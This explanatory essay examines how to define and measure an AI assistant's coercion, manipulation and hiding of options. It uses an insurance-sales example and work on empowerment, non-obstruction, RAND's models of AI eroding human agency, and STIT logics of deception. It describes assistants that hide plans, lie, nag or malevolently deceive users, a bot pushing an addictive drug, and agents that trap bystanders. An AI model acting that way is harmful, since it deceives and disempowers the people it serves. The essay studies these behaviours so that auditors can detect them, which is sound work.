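A person locked in a room with a keypad is able to press the right four digits, but if she doesn't know them, we would normally say that she can't get out. If the door is unlocked and she wrongly believes it is locked, we would say that she can leave. The difference seems to be how much effort it would take her to learn how to get out. Trying the handle takes a second, while finding the code could take 10,000 attempts. By this standard, the assistant has removed option A if the woman couldn't find it with a reasonable search before she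 has to decide. If she could, A is still available and she has overlooked it.

A drawback of this standard is that one lie can both remove an option and change a belief. This happens if the assistant falsely tells a customer that A has sold out and she has no time to check. An auditor can still distinguish the two effects by telling some customers where to buy A. If they then buy it, ignorance was the only obstacle, but telling them will make no difference if the insurer has stopped selling A.

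Nozick raised a related puzzle and left it open. If earlier coercion has made an action impossible for a person, who now never thinks of it, has the coercer coerced them into not doing it? Nozick's own conditions make it hard to say yes, because a person cannot refrain from an action to avoid a penalty without thinking of the action.

### Sludge

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "sludge" to mean deliberate efforts to make an action harder than it needs to be, so that fewer people choose it. This definition again depends on a baseline, in this case how hard the action needs to be. For example, an insurer may need some medical details before it can sell a plan, so only the unnecessary pages of its form count as sludge.

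We can treat those pages as a small penalty. In Zimmerman's formula, a threat coerces only if the utility of complying and escaping the penalty exceeds the utility of refusing and suffering it by at least some threshold. He admits that nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" is clearly below it, and he is unsure about a demand for 199 dollars backed by a threat to throw ink on a 200-dollar blazer. If the extra pages take 150 dollars' worth of the woman's time, A comes to 2,150 dollars and B, at 2,100, is better by only 50, a far smaller difference than in a threat at gunpoint.

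A penalty can be a feeling such as shame, as well as a loss of time or money. Researchers in El Paso put mirrors inside shopping carts to make shoppers more aware of their weight while they bought food. Kiener reports an argument by the philosopher B. Caloia that the shame this causes obese shoppers could be severe enough to make the mirrors coercive.

But the same form removes plan A for anyone who can't read it or can't find a required document before enrolment closes. Suppose that 50 customers in every 100 want A, and the form stops 25 of them. The total variation distance is 0.25 whether those 25 were unwilling or unable to finish. An auditor could investigate which it was by paying a random group of customers generously for their time. The form was a penalty for those who then complete it, and it had probably removed the option for many of those who still fail.

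### What hidden removal does to Raz's line

In the post about Petrov, Stuart Armstrong suggested that coercion is probably easier to define than manipulation, because we feel it when our options narrow. But sometimes we don't notice the narrowing, and he thought this seemed to be manipulation. Under Nozick's conditions, too, nobody can be coerced by a threat they don't know about. The handout gives the example of a man who doesn't know he would be caught and punished if he robbed a bank, and who is therefore unfree to rob it even though nobody has coerced him.

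This is a problem for Raz, who said that manipulation doesn't interfere with options. Others have defined manipulation more widely. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) mentions Joel Rudinow's conception, which involves manoeuvring someone into a situation with very few options.

Raz's line also has trouble with coercion by bluff. If the assistant convinces the woman that it will delete her records if she buys A, it has coerced her, even if it has no way to delete them. The bluff changed her beliefs about her options but not the options themselves, since she could still have bought A and kept her records.

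One way to defend Raz is to split the hidden removal into two acts. Taking A off the list interferes with her options, while letting her think the list is complete interferes with how she decides, and this second act is the manipulation. If the assistant had said "I only sell plan C", it would have done only the first. I think this defence works for hidden removal, but a bluff is still coercion that works entirely through belief. Raz's contrast is therefore better as a guide to what an act affects than as a complete test for whether it is coercion or manipulation.

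### Acts 1, 2 and 7

Dropping A and B from the list (act 1) removes those options if the woman has no realistic way to find and buy them elsewhere in time. Otherwise it hides them. Neither is coercion, because the assistant threatens nothing. If the assistant also presents the list as complete, it misleads her about her options, which is a strong candidate for manipulation.

The long form in front of A (act 2) penalizes choosing A for most customers and removes A for those who can't complete the form. It is not coercion by Nozick's conditions unless the assistant uses the form as a threat, and even then the burden would be too small to coerce most people. Wertheimer would add that filling in a form is usually a reasonable alternative to giving up the plan.

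Nagging (act 7) resembles a threat, since it amounts to "take C or I'll keep asking." But the woman prefers A to C by 200 dollars, so buying C to stop the questions makes sense only if they bother her more than losing 200 dollars would. If they bother her less and she buys C anyway, the penalty can't explain her choice. In that case, the nagging has probably worn her down until she stopped comparing the plans, which makes it manipulation under Raz's distinction.

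## Measuring how much choice a person has left

In the insurance case, hiding plans A and B takes more choice away from the woman than putting a long form in front of A. To say how much more, we need a way to measure a set of options. Economists have tried counting the options. Computer scientists have measured how much a person's actions can affect what happens, or how many different goals the person could reach.

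### Counting options

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) looked for a ranking of option sets that satisfies three plausible axioms.

1. Two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
2. A set of two different options offers more freedom than a set with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

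Only one ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it ranks sets by their number of options. To see why, take four plans, A, B, C and D. By the first axiom, {A} and {C} rank equally, so by the third, {A, B} and {B, C} do too. {B} and {D} also rank equally, and adding C to both makes {B, C} equal to {C, D}. So {A, B} is equal to {C, D}, and the same steps work for any two sets of the same size. The second axiom puts {A, B} above {A}, and adding C to both puts {A, B, C} above {A, C}. Adding an option therefore always raises a set's rank, so a set S offers at least as much freedom as a set T exactly when |S| ≥ |T|.

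This has awkward results. If an insurer sells plan C under four names, a list of those four ranks above a list of A, B and C. In the literature's usual example, a train alone and a blue car alone are equal by the first axiom. Add a red car to both, and the third axiom makes "train or red car" equal to "blue car or red car", although most people would say that only the first gives a real choice of how to travel. Some economists have tried ranking sets by their range instead, but range and number can conflict. Three plans priced at 1,200, 1,210 and 1,220 dollars rank above two plans priced at 1,200 and 2,000 dollars by number, but below them by range.

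Amartya Sen objected that counting options leaves out what people want. Three dreadful options count as much as three excellent ones, and by the first axiom, someone forced to hop home on one leg is as free as someone forced to walk. Sen concluded that we can't judge freedom without considering preferences.

The difficulty is deciding whose preferences to use. If only the woman's present favourite, A, matters, a list containing only A is as good as the full list, and the measure no longer reflects how much choice she has. Another proposal counts the options that some reasonable person might pick. For people who only want the lowest expected cost, C is cheapest when the chance of a hospital stay is below 15 percent, and A is cheapest when it is above about 16.7 percent. B counts only if some reasonable customer's chance of a hospital stay is between those two figures.

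Counting options also ignores why an option is unavailable. The count falls by the same amount whether a plan sold out or the assistant hid it. Ryan (2012) notes in a set of lecture slides, *Freedom*, that these rankings take the list of possible options as given and so ignore "negative freedoms" (freedom from interference by other people).

### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a different measure, which they called empowerment. They wanted a general drive for artificial creatures with no particular task. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open today, because it is good to be prepared.

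Empowerment is the channel capacity from a person's actions to what the person later perceives:

E = max I(a; s′)

Here a is the action, s′ is the later state, and I is mutual information, the quantity used earlier to illustrate Turner's test. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose actions, so empowerment depends only on what she could do. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

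Suppose a person must leave a room with four exits, each to a different corridor. Her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With one exit, it is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If she may also stay, it is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits with four exits and log₂ 2 = 1 bit with one. So the measurement depends on which later states we count.

Empowerment works better than counting when results are uncertain. If a revolving floor sends her to a random corridor no matter which exit she picks, she could still end up in any of the four corridors, but her empowerment is zero. Empowerment can also reflect what she knows. Suppose one of two buttons buys plan A and the other buys plan C, and the wiring is random. Her empowerment is 1 bit if she knows which button buys which plan and 0 if she doesn't, so an assistant could lower it by removing the buttons' labels.

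But like the count of options, empowerment does not depend on whether the states are worth reaching. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example where this leads to a bad choice. A person has one of four possible goals, and a robot can either let the person reach any of them or block all four and connect a board of seven useless switches. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 sequences, or 9 bits. Letting the person reach any of the goals gives only 13 distinguishable sequences, or about 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximises empowerment would block the goals and connect the switches.

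### Assistants that try to empower people

Despite this, empowerment is an appealing aim for AI assistants because the assistant doesn't have to guess what its user wants. It only has to put the user in a position to do many things. This can fail when the user's goal is a state with few options. For example, an assistant that puts too much weight on empowerment may keep a simulated spacecraft from landing, since a craft on the ground has few places left to go.

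*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant. The method looks for text that a programmer would almost certainly have written anyway. A language model estimates the probability of each next piece of text, and the method multiplies these probabilities until the product falls below a threshold. If four successive pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the running products are 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19. With a threshold of 0.25, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next decision.

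Eighteen people preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78 percent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often, although it made 38 percent fewer of them. This is good evidence that the assistant stops making suggestions at the right time, though the study was small. It's weaker evidence that empowerment measures choice, because the method computes how predictable the next bit of code is, and a programmer with predictable habits may still have wanted to do something else this time.

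Increasing one person's empowerment can also reduce another person's. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants in small grid worlds with two simulated people, a user and a bystander. Each person had to reach a key and then a star. Both could stand on the star at once, so they weren't competing. The assistant tried to increase only the user's empowerment, and in one layout it did this by pushing a box that then blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. Another assistant, which could freeze the bystander for four steps, learned to do so.

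Moving the key and the star around produced 110 layouts, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway. All the layouts had a bottleneck that a box could block, so we can't infer from this result how often the assistant would disempower a bystander elsewhere. When the assistant's objective included the bystander's empowerment too, that empowerment rose in 52 percent of the 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. But the user earned less reward than before.

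### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to repair empowerment by bringing goals back in, without asking which goal a person has. For each possible goal g, they estimate C(g), the probability that the person would reach g if they wanted it, with a discount for delay. A person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

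where the sum is over all the goals and ζ is a number greater than 1. They suggest 2. This choice rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has a sum of 4 × (½)² = 1.

In the insurance case, the three goals are to get A, B or C. If the woman could get any of them for sure, her power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If half the people who want A give up on the long form, C(A) is ½, the sum is 2.25, and her power is 1.17 bits. Hiding A and B completely brings it to zero. Unlike a count of options, the formula can give a partial score to an obstacle that stops only some people.

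The sum can also penalise a list of plans that is too long. Suppose she is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the plan she wants, whichever it is, as any particular other plan. With 6 plans, she picks the one she wants 60 percent of the time, and the sum is 2.1. With 50 plans, she picks it 13 percent of the time, and the sum falls to 0.86. Empowerment meanwhile rises from 2.6 bits to 5.6, because it assumes she could use her actions perfectly. Heitzig and Potham derive the best length for such a list, which here is 6.

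They also combine different people's power in a way that protects those who have least. At one setting of their formula, if two people each have 1 bit of power, no gain for one can make up for the other losing theirs. An assistant with this objective would have a strong reason not to trap a bystander in a hallway. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), models people as expecting the worst that the AI hasn't ruled out, which gives the AI a reason to make promises and label its buttons properly.

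These results are mostly about toy cases. Heitzig and Potham also expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helps them reach their goals, for example by making everyone think that everyone else will cooperate. An AI that maximised human power could therefore deceive people, and the deception would improve its score on the power metric alone. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a penalty for such false beliefs could discourage this.

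Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine the mutual information between a person's goal and what happens, which they call goal revelation. Like the similar score used earlier for Turner's test, it stays the same if someone swaps the outcomes so that nobody gets what they want. Heitzig and Potham's measure changes in this case because every C(g) falls to zero.

Success does guarantee some goal revelation, though. Let P be the share of people who get what they wanted, N the number of possible goals, and K the average number of goals that an outcome satisfies. If the goals are equally common, the score is at least

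P log₂(P ÷ (K/N)) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) ÷ (1 − K/N))

If each customer gets one of three plans and 90 percent get the one they wanted, the guarantee is about 1.02 bits. If everyone ends up with plan C, P is one third and the guarantee is zero. An operator could compute the guarantee from its logs only if they record what each customer wanted.

### Attainable utility and non-obstruction

A person who can reach ten goals today and ten different ones tomorrow has the same total power, but may have lost the one goal that mattered. Alex Turner's proposals avoid this by looking at each goal separately. With Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), he proposed penalising an AI for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The penalty for an action a is

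Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

where Qᵢ(a) is the score the AI could still expect on goal i after taking the action. Breaking a vase is costly because it spoils every goal that needs the vase. The bars mean that gains count as well as losses, which discourages the AI from gathering power.

As Heitzig and Potham point out, this formula is about the AI's abilities, so it protects people only indirectly. Turner's non-obstruction condition, described earlier, is about people's abilities. Let V(g) be how well people would achieve goal g if they had that goal and acted as they really would. Non-obstruction requires that turning the AI on not lower V(g) for any goal on the list.

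Hiding plan A fails this test even if the assistant also takes 100 dollars off C, because people who want A do worse, and gains to other people can't make up for that. In the earlier example of the ticked box, 30 of the 50 people who favoured A ended up with C out of habit. If we include that habit in our predictions, V(A) falls from 1 to 0.4 and the default fails the test, but if we assume that people always untick a box they don't want, V(A) stays at 1 and the default passes. Applying the test correctly therefore requires an accurate model of how people choose, and the designer and auditor may not have one.

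The list of goals is also a problem, because if it includes poisoning a neighbour, an otherwise helpful AI counts as obstructive for refusing to explain how. The comparison with "off" is easier to pass than it sounds, because someone who has relied on an assistant for years may have forgotten how to compare plans, and almost any assistant would then do better than none.

A penalty for an AI's side effects has to specify which of people's later actions count toward it. If the AI is penalized for everything people do after it acts, it has a reason to stop them from doing much, but if it isn't penalized for their choices, it can avoid the penalty by getting them to do its work. Any rule between these two has to distinguish choices the AI manipulated from choices it merely made possible.

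### What a recommender could ever show

In a recommender system, a person's options depend on what the system will display. In *Recommendations and User Agency* (2020), Sarah Dean, Sarah Rich and Benjamin Recht asked which items a user could get a system to recommend by changing their ratings. An item is reachable for a user if some permitted change to their ratings would put it among the top recommendations. For a common class of recommenders, an auditor can compute which items are reachable from the model, without running experiments on users.

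Suppose an insurance assistant scores plans on price and cover. Plan A gets 0 for price and 1 for cover, plan C gets 1 and 0, and plan B gets 0.4 for both. The assistant asks how much weight, w, the customer puts on price, gives cover the remaining 1 − w, and recommends the plan with the highest total. A scores 1 − w, C scores w, and B always scores 0.4. Since either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, no answer will lead the assistant to recommend B. B is still in the catalogue, and possibly nobody meant to disfavour it. If the assistant showed its top two plans, B would become reachable, for example at w = 0.8.

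Reachability is a weak test of choice. A film that appears only after a user has given false ratings to two hundred others is formally reachable, so a useful audit also has to measure how much effort it takes to reach an item. An item can also be reachable even though the system promotes a different one at every opportunity.

### Decisions made by groups

Groups make many important decisions, such as when a committee picks a company's health plan. The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) models such decisions with decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, no matter what everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. The report tracks the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

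In a company committee of five people that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If the company replaces two members with AI systems, there are still ten, but only one is entirely human. If it instead removes two members without replacing them, the minimal coalitions are still all human but shrink to two members each. RAND calls the first change AI enfranchisement and the second human disenfranchisement.

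In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says people might be unable to recover from this because they would have lost the necessary skills and because AI would be costly to remove from so many institutions. He suggests watching trends, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more alternatives, any rule for combining individual preferences into a group ranking that meets certain reasonable conditions lets one person's preferences always determine the group's. *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* (Eaves, 2018) restates these conditions in formal logic so that designers could test software against them. Majority voting escapes Arrow's result because majority preferences can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C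 and C beats A. This gives power to whoever sets the agenda.

Suppose three committee members rank the plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. An assistant that wants C to win can put A against B first. A wins, and then loses to C. Members who foresee this could vote strategically, and B would win instead. But the assistant could then put B against C first and leave A for the final vote. Strategic voters would choose C, because they know that B would lose to A in the final vote.

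RAND calls this kind of influence agenda control. The AI has no vote, but it shapes which alternatives reach the people who vote. It can also omit an alternative, and the members may then never know about it. An auditor who looked only at the votes would find that any two members are still decisive. But if no plan can reach the committee without the assistant, the assistant belongs to every coalition that could adopt A. The metrics therefore detect agenda control only if the auditor treats the agenda as part of the voting rule.

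### Talking her into C

Suppose the assistant leaves all three plans on the list but persuades the woman to buy C. The table compares this with hiding A and B, and with a form that makes half the people who want A give up. In every case the goals are to get A, to get B and to get C.

| Measure | Full list | A and B hidden | Long form for A | Persuaded to buy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
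| Empowerment, in bits | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Heitzig and Potham's power, in bits | 1.58 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| Non-obstruction | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The last column is the same as the first because each measure depends on what she could get if she wanted it, and she could still get A. Reachability also stays the same if the assistant would recommend A to anyone who asked for it. Similarly, a committee has the same decisive coalitions after all its members have been talked into C.

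A different list of goals can catch some of these cases. Suppose one goal is to pay the lowest expected cost. If the assistant lies about her chance of a hospital stay, she buys C and misses that goal, so her power falls and the lie fails the non-obstruction test. Telling her the true fact about the clinic needn't lower her power. But this works only for goals that a false belief would make her miss. If the assistant teaches her to care less about large bills, her own goal changes, but she can still reach every goal on the list. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes makes the related objection that attainable utility treats people as free to choose and ignores what caused their decisions.

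## A logic in which one agent settles another's choice

To describe an assistant talking the woman into plan C, we need to know both what she could choose and what she would choose. STIT ("seeing to it that"), a family of logics, can represent both. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) places STIT among the logics that identify an action with its result. A STIT formula can therefore express that an assistant saw to it that a customer bought C, but not whether the assistant begged, lied or ticked a box.

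### Moments, histories and choices

STIT treats time as a tree that branches towards the future. A moment is a point in the tree, and a history is one complete path through it. Suppose the assistant can either show the woman all three plans or leave out A, and she then buys one. Five histories pass through the first moment. In three, she sees the full list and buys A, B or C. In the other two, she sees the short list and buys B or C.

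An agent's choices at a moment divide the histories passing through that moment into groups that don't overlap (a partition). Here the assistant has two choices, the group of three histories and the group of two. It can rule out either group, but it can't pick one history from the group that remains, because the rest depends on her. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) describes choice in STIT as limiting the possible courses of events.

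There are two common ways to define "agent i sees to it that φ", where φ is any statement.

- The Chellas operator, [i stit] φ, is true if φ holds in every history in the group that i has chosen.
- The deliberative operator, [i dstit] φ, also requires that φ be false in at least one history passing through the same moment.

If the assistant leaves out A, it sees to it in both senses that she doesn't buy A. In the Chellas sense, it also sees to it that two and two make four and that she buys some plan, even though she buys one in all five histories. The deliberative operator excludes both because neither could have been false.

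STIT also assumes that agents who act at the same moment choose independently. *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic* (Broersen and Meyer, 2014) says that one agent's choice can't impair the others' capacity to choose. To change what the woman can do, an assistant must therefore act before she does.

### The fruit example

In *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, Lorini and Sartor (2014) set out to define influence in this logic. They prove that the obvious definition, [i stit] X [j dstit] φ, is never true. The formula means that agent i sees to it that agent j will deliberatively see to it that φ, where X stands for "at the next moment".

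To see why, suppose the assistant's choice guaranteed that the woman would deliberatively buy B. Then she would buy B in every history that choice left open. But her purchase is deliberative only if she doesn't buy B in some history passing through the moment of purchase. The assistant can't have ruled out that history, because its earlier choice can't separate histories that are still undivided when she buys. So in that history she would both buy B and not buy it, which is a contradiction.

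Lorini and Sartor take their solution from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that a person acts freely if she would have acted differently had she chosen to, even if her character and circumstances determined her choice. Their logic therefore marks at least one of an agent's choices at each moment as rational, meaning that it fits her preferences. To influence her, another agent only has to guarantee what she will do if she chooses rationally.

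In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table. Agent 1 eats one, and then agent 2 eats one of the two that remain. Agent 2 prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the pear. If agent 1 eats the apple, agent 2 can still eat either the banana or the pear, but only the banana is rational. Agent 1 has therefore influenced her to eat the banana. The general definition is

[i infl j] φ = [i stit] X [j rdstit] φ

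where [j rdstit] φ means that if j's choice is rational, j deliberatively sees to it that φ. In words, i sees to it that every rational choice j could make next will lead to φ, and j also has some choice that might not.

Agent 2's act is therefore voluntary, since the tree still contains the history in which she eats the pear, and nothing stops her from reaching for the pear. Her act is also determined, because she won't reach for the pear if she follows her preferences. The same analysis applies to an assistant that drops plan A from the list. The woman buys B, her second choice, although she could have bought C.

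Under this definition, i's act must be enough for j's act but need not make any difference to it. For example, if agent 1 eats the pear, agent 2 will eat the apple, but she would also have eaten it if she were alone. The formula still counts this as influence. Lorini and Sartor therefore define "strong influence", which also requires that φ was not already inevitable for a rational j.

Strong influence doesn't solve the problem, though. Agent 1 could have eaten the apple, and agent 2 would then have eaten the banana. Since agent 2's eating the apple was not inevitable, agent 1 strongly influenced her to eat it, under this definition, by leaving it on the table. The definition only requires that some act open to agent 1 would have allowed a different outcome. To exclude this case, we would have to compare agent 1's act with a particular baseline, such as eating nothing.

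### John, the bot and Ann

In the fruit example, agent 1 changes what agent 2 can do. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) extends the logic to influence through beliefs. It uses "regimentation" for influence by adding or removing choices, and "persuasion" for changing another agent's beliefs.

Their example has both. John has back pain and looks for medical advice online. A bot tells him that a drug will remove all his pain and that he can take it for as long as he likes without becoming dependent. The bot knows that the drug is addictive and seriously harmful. John buys it and starts taking it. His wife, Ann, learns that the pills are dangerous and takes them out of the closet, so John stops taking them.

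To represent this, the logic gives each agent a set of histories that are possible as far as the agent knows. The agent considers some of these plausible, and believes whatever is true in all the plausible ones. Each history is also good, neutral or bad for each agent. An optimistic agent is rational if it picks an action whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as that of any other action. A pessimistic agent compares the worst plausible outcomes instead.

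In the formulas below, Kᵢ φ means that i knows φ given its own choice, and Bᵢ φ means that i believes φ. The formula [j rstit] φ means that if j is rational, j sees to it that φ in the Chellas sense.

| Term | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Kᵢ [i dstit] X [j rstit] φ | i knowingly ensures that j, if rational, will see to it that φ, and this was not inevitable |
| Persuasion | Kᵢ [i dstit] X Bⱼ φ | i knowingly ensures that j will believe φ, and this was not inevitable |
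| Deception | Persuasion ∧ Bᵢ X ¬φ | i persuades j of φ and believes that φ will be false |
| Malevolent deception | Deception ∧ Bᵢ X (Bⱼ φ → badⱼ) | i also believes that if j believes φ, things will be bad for j |
| Benevolent deception | Deception ∧ Bᵢ X (Bⱼ φ → goodⱼ) | i also believes that if j believes φ, things will be good for j |
| Reckless deception | Deception ∧ ¬Kᵢ X (Bⱼ φ → goodⱼ) ∧ ¬Kᵢ X (Bⱼ φ → badⱼ) | i deceives j without knowing whether the belief will be good or bad for j |

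Their example of benevolent deception is an atheist philosopher who persuades people that they will go to heaven if they behave well. They also define "smooth-talking", in which i persuades j of something without knowing whether it is true. An assistant does this if, without having checked, it assures the woman that plan C covers her clinic.

We can now follow the bot's influence step by step.

1. The bot knows that if it recommends the drug, John will believe that taking it is the only way to remove his pain and that it won't make him addicted.
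2. John considers a history good exactly when he is neither in pain nor addicted, so he now believes that taking the drug is his only good option.
3. The bot knows that John is optimistic, so he will take the drug if he is rational.
4. John is able to refuse, and the bot knows this too.

The bot has therefore influenced John to take the drug by persuading him. It has also deceived him, because it persuaded him that he could take the drug without becoming addicted while knowing this was false. The deception was malevolent because the bot also knew that addiction would be bad for him.

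Once Ann has hidden the pills, John can only go without them. Bonnet and colleagues prove that an agent with only one available action is always rational in taking it, whether optimistic or pessimistic, because there is no better alternative. So John "rationally" goes without the pills, and Ann has influenced him to do so without needing to change his opinion of the drug.

### A person with one option left

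Under Lorini and Sartor's definition, Ann would not have influenced John. They use the deliberative operator for the person influenced, so that person must still be able to do something else. Bonnet and colleagues use it for the influencer, so it is the influencer who must have had an alternative. They mention that a deliberative version of the other operator is possible, but their definition of influence doesn't use it.

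| Definition | Was j's response avoidable before i acted? | Can j still do otherwise afterwards? | Did Ann influence John? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence (Lorini and Sartor) | Not required | Required | No |
| Strong influence (Lorini and Sartor) | Required | Required | No |
| Influence (Bonnet and colleagues) | Required | Not required | Yes |

Lorini and Sartor's verdict seems closer to how we normally talk about choices. Ann settled what John would do, but she left him nothing to decide. However, their definition has an awkward result in the insurance case. If the assistant hides only A, it influences the woman to buy B. If it hides both A and B and she must buy a plan, it hasn't influenced her to buy C, although it has interfered more. If she could also go without insurance but would rather buy C, then hiding A and B does influence her.

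An auditor who used this definition would therefore have to record removed options separately. The definition from Bonnet and colleagues always covers removal, but an auditor who used it would also have to describe a prisoner as rationally choosing to stay in his cell.

### Influence that is only probable

All of these definitions require a guaranteed result. When the assistant ticks C in advance, C's share rises from 20 to 60 percent of customers, but the assistant hasn't seen to it that a rational customer buys C. For a customer who prefers A, the only rational choice is A, whether or not the box is ticked. By the same standard, the persuading chatbot in the e-book experiment influenced nobody, unless we can identify people for whom the result was certain.

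We could get around this in Lorini and Sartor's logic by marking "leave the box ticked" as rational for the 40 customers in every 100 who switched. The logic allows this because, as they note, it doesn't yet connect rational choices to preferences over outcomes. But "rational" would then mean only "what this person will do", and we still wouldn't know which 40 people to apply it to. Bonnet and colleagues' version does connect rational choices to preferences, so it doesn't allow this.

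A better solution would be to add probabilities. *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (Broersen, 2011) defines an attempt as the choice that maximises the chance of success, so an agent can try something and fail. This definition doesn't quite fit the ticked box. If the assistant could also have hidden A and B, which would have sold more of C, then ticking the box didn't maximise its chance of selling C and, taken literally, the definition would not count the default as an attempt to sell C. To measure influence, we would want to know how much an act raised the probability of an outcome, even if another act would have raised it more.

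The logic also treats beliefs as all or nothing. Suppose the woman is choosing only between A and C, where C is good for her without a hospital stay and bad with one, and A is neutral either way. An optimist buys C and a pessimist buys A. The lie that halves her estimate of her chance of a stay changes neither choice, because she still considers a stay plausible. The assistant could persuade the pessimist to switch only by convincing her that she won't go to hospital at all, whereas halving her estimate was enough when she compared expected costs.

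Bonnet and colleagues plan to add degrees of belief. Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025) use them in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, with a different logic that assigns each argument in a conversation a strength between 0 and 1. They apply it to a real exchange in which a man told a chatbot that his purpose was to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and the chatbot called this wise. In their model, the man's belief in his purpose rises from 0.2 to 0.8, falls to 0.4 when he questions the chatbot, and returns to 0.8 after it praises his training. They set the threshold for belief at 0.3 and conclude that the chatbot manipulated him.

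This can represent gradual influence, which the earlier logic can't. But the numbers are starting assumptions of the model, and so is the claim that the chatbot didn't believe its own praise. The example therefore shows how to reason from a description of two minds to a verdict of manipulation, but it isn't evidence about what either believed.

### Fixed tastes and known options

In the logic of Bonnet and colleagues, an action can change facts, beliefs and which histories remain open, but never how good a history is for anyone. The logic can still represent threats, because a history includes everything that happens later. A history in which the woman buys A and loses her medical records can be bad for her from the start. The logic can't represent an assistant that spends months teaching her to care less about large bills, because this changes her preferences.

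Lorini and Sartor's logic has the opposite problem, because it doesn't connect the choices that are rational for agent 2 at one moment with those that are rational at another. If agent 1 somehow gave her a craving for pears, the formula could describe this in the same way as agent 1 taking the apple. Both would count as influence, and the logic couldn't distinguish changing her tastes from changing her options.

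Bonnet and colleagues also assume that people know exactly what they can do. If the woman can take an action, she knows that she can, and it follows from their other assumptions that if she can't, she knows that too. This rules out the earlier case, in which the assistant falsely claims that plan A has sold out. We could represent the lie by saying that she knows she can click a button but is wrong about what the click will buy. But then whoever builds the model has to decide whether the assistant has removed an option or changed a belief.

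The definition of malevolent deception has a more technical flaw. The formula "Bⱼ φ → badⱼ" is true whenever things will be bad for j, whatever j believes, so it doesn't require the belief to cause the harm. Suppose John is dying of a painful illness and a bot tells him, falsely, that his football team has won. If the bot believes that John's future will be bad in any case, the lie counts as malevolent even though it is kind. A causal model could avoid this by comparing how well off John would be with and without the belief.

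The categories also overlap. A deceiver who believes that a lie will do harm, but doesn't know it, is both malevolent and reckless by these formulas. This overlap matters less, since we could fix it by using belief in all three definitions.

### Side effects and open pressure

In ordinary speech, "deliberate" suggests that an agent meant to do something. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, object that the deliberative operator doesn't capture this intention. Suppose a driver crashes his car to collect the insurance, and the crash kills someone. The death was avoidable and followed from his choice, so he "deliberatively" saw to it that the person died, even though he meant only to wreck the car.

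Bonnet and colleagues add a knowledge condition, which excuses a driver who had no idea that anyone would die, but not one who knew and didn't care. They describe influence as intentional, yet their formula requires only that the influencer know the effect. Definitions of deception in causal games also require intent. An assistant that truthfully mentions the clinic because the woman asked, and knows that this will lead her to buy C, has influenced her by Bonnet and colleagues' definition even if it has no interest in the sale.

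Leturc and Bonnet's alternative is based on the logic of "bringing it about that" (BIAT). It has one operator for everything that follows from an agent's actions and another for the effects the agent deliberately brings about. The two operators distinguish the wrecked car from the death, but the modeler has to list each agent's deliberate effects in advance, and these are hard to establish for an AI system.

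With these operators, they define manipulation as deliberately getting someone to do something while deliberately keeping them from knowing it. Coercion is deliberately getting someone to act deliberately while making sure they know they are being made to act. In their example, an online seller manipulates a buyer by building his trust to get him to buy and hiding this strategy. If the buyer doesn't trust the seller, knows that the seller means to make him buy, and buys anyway, this counts as coercion under the formula.

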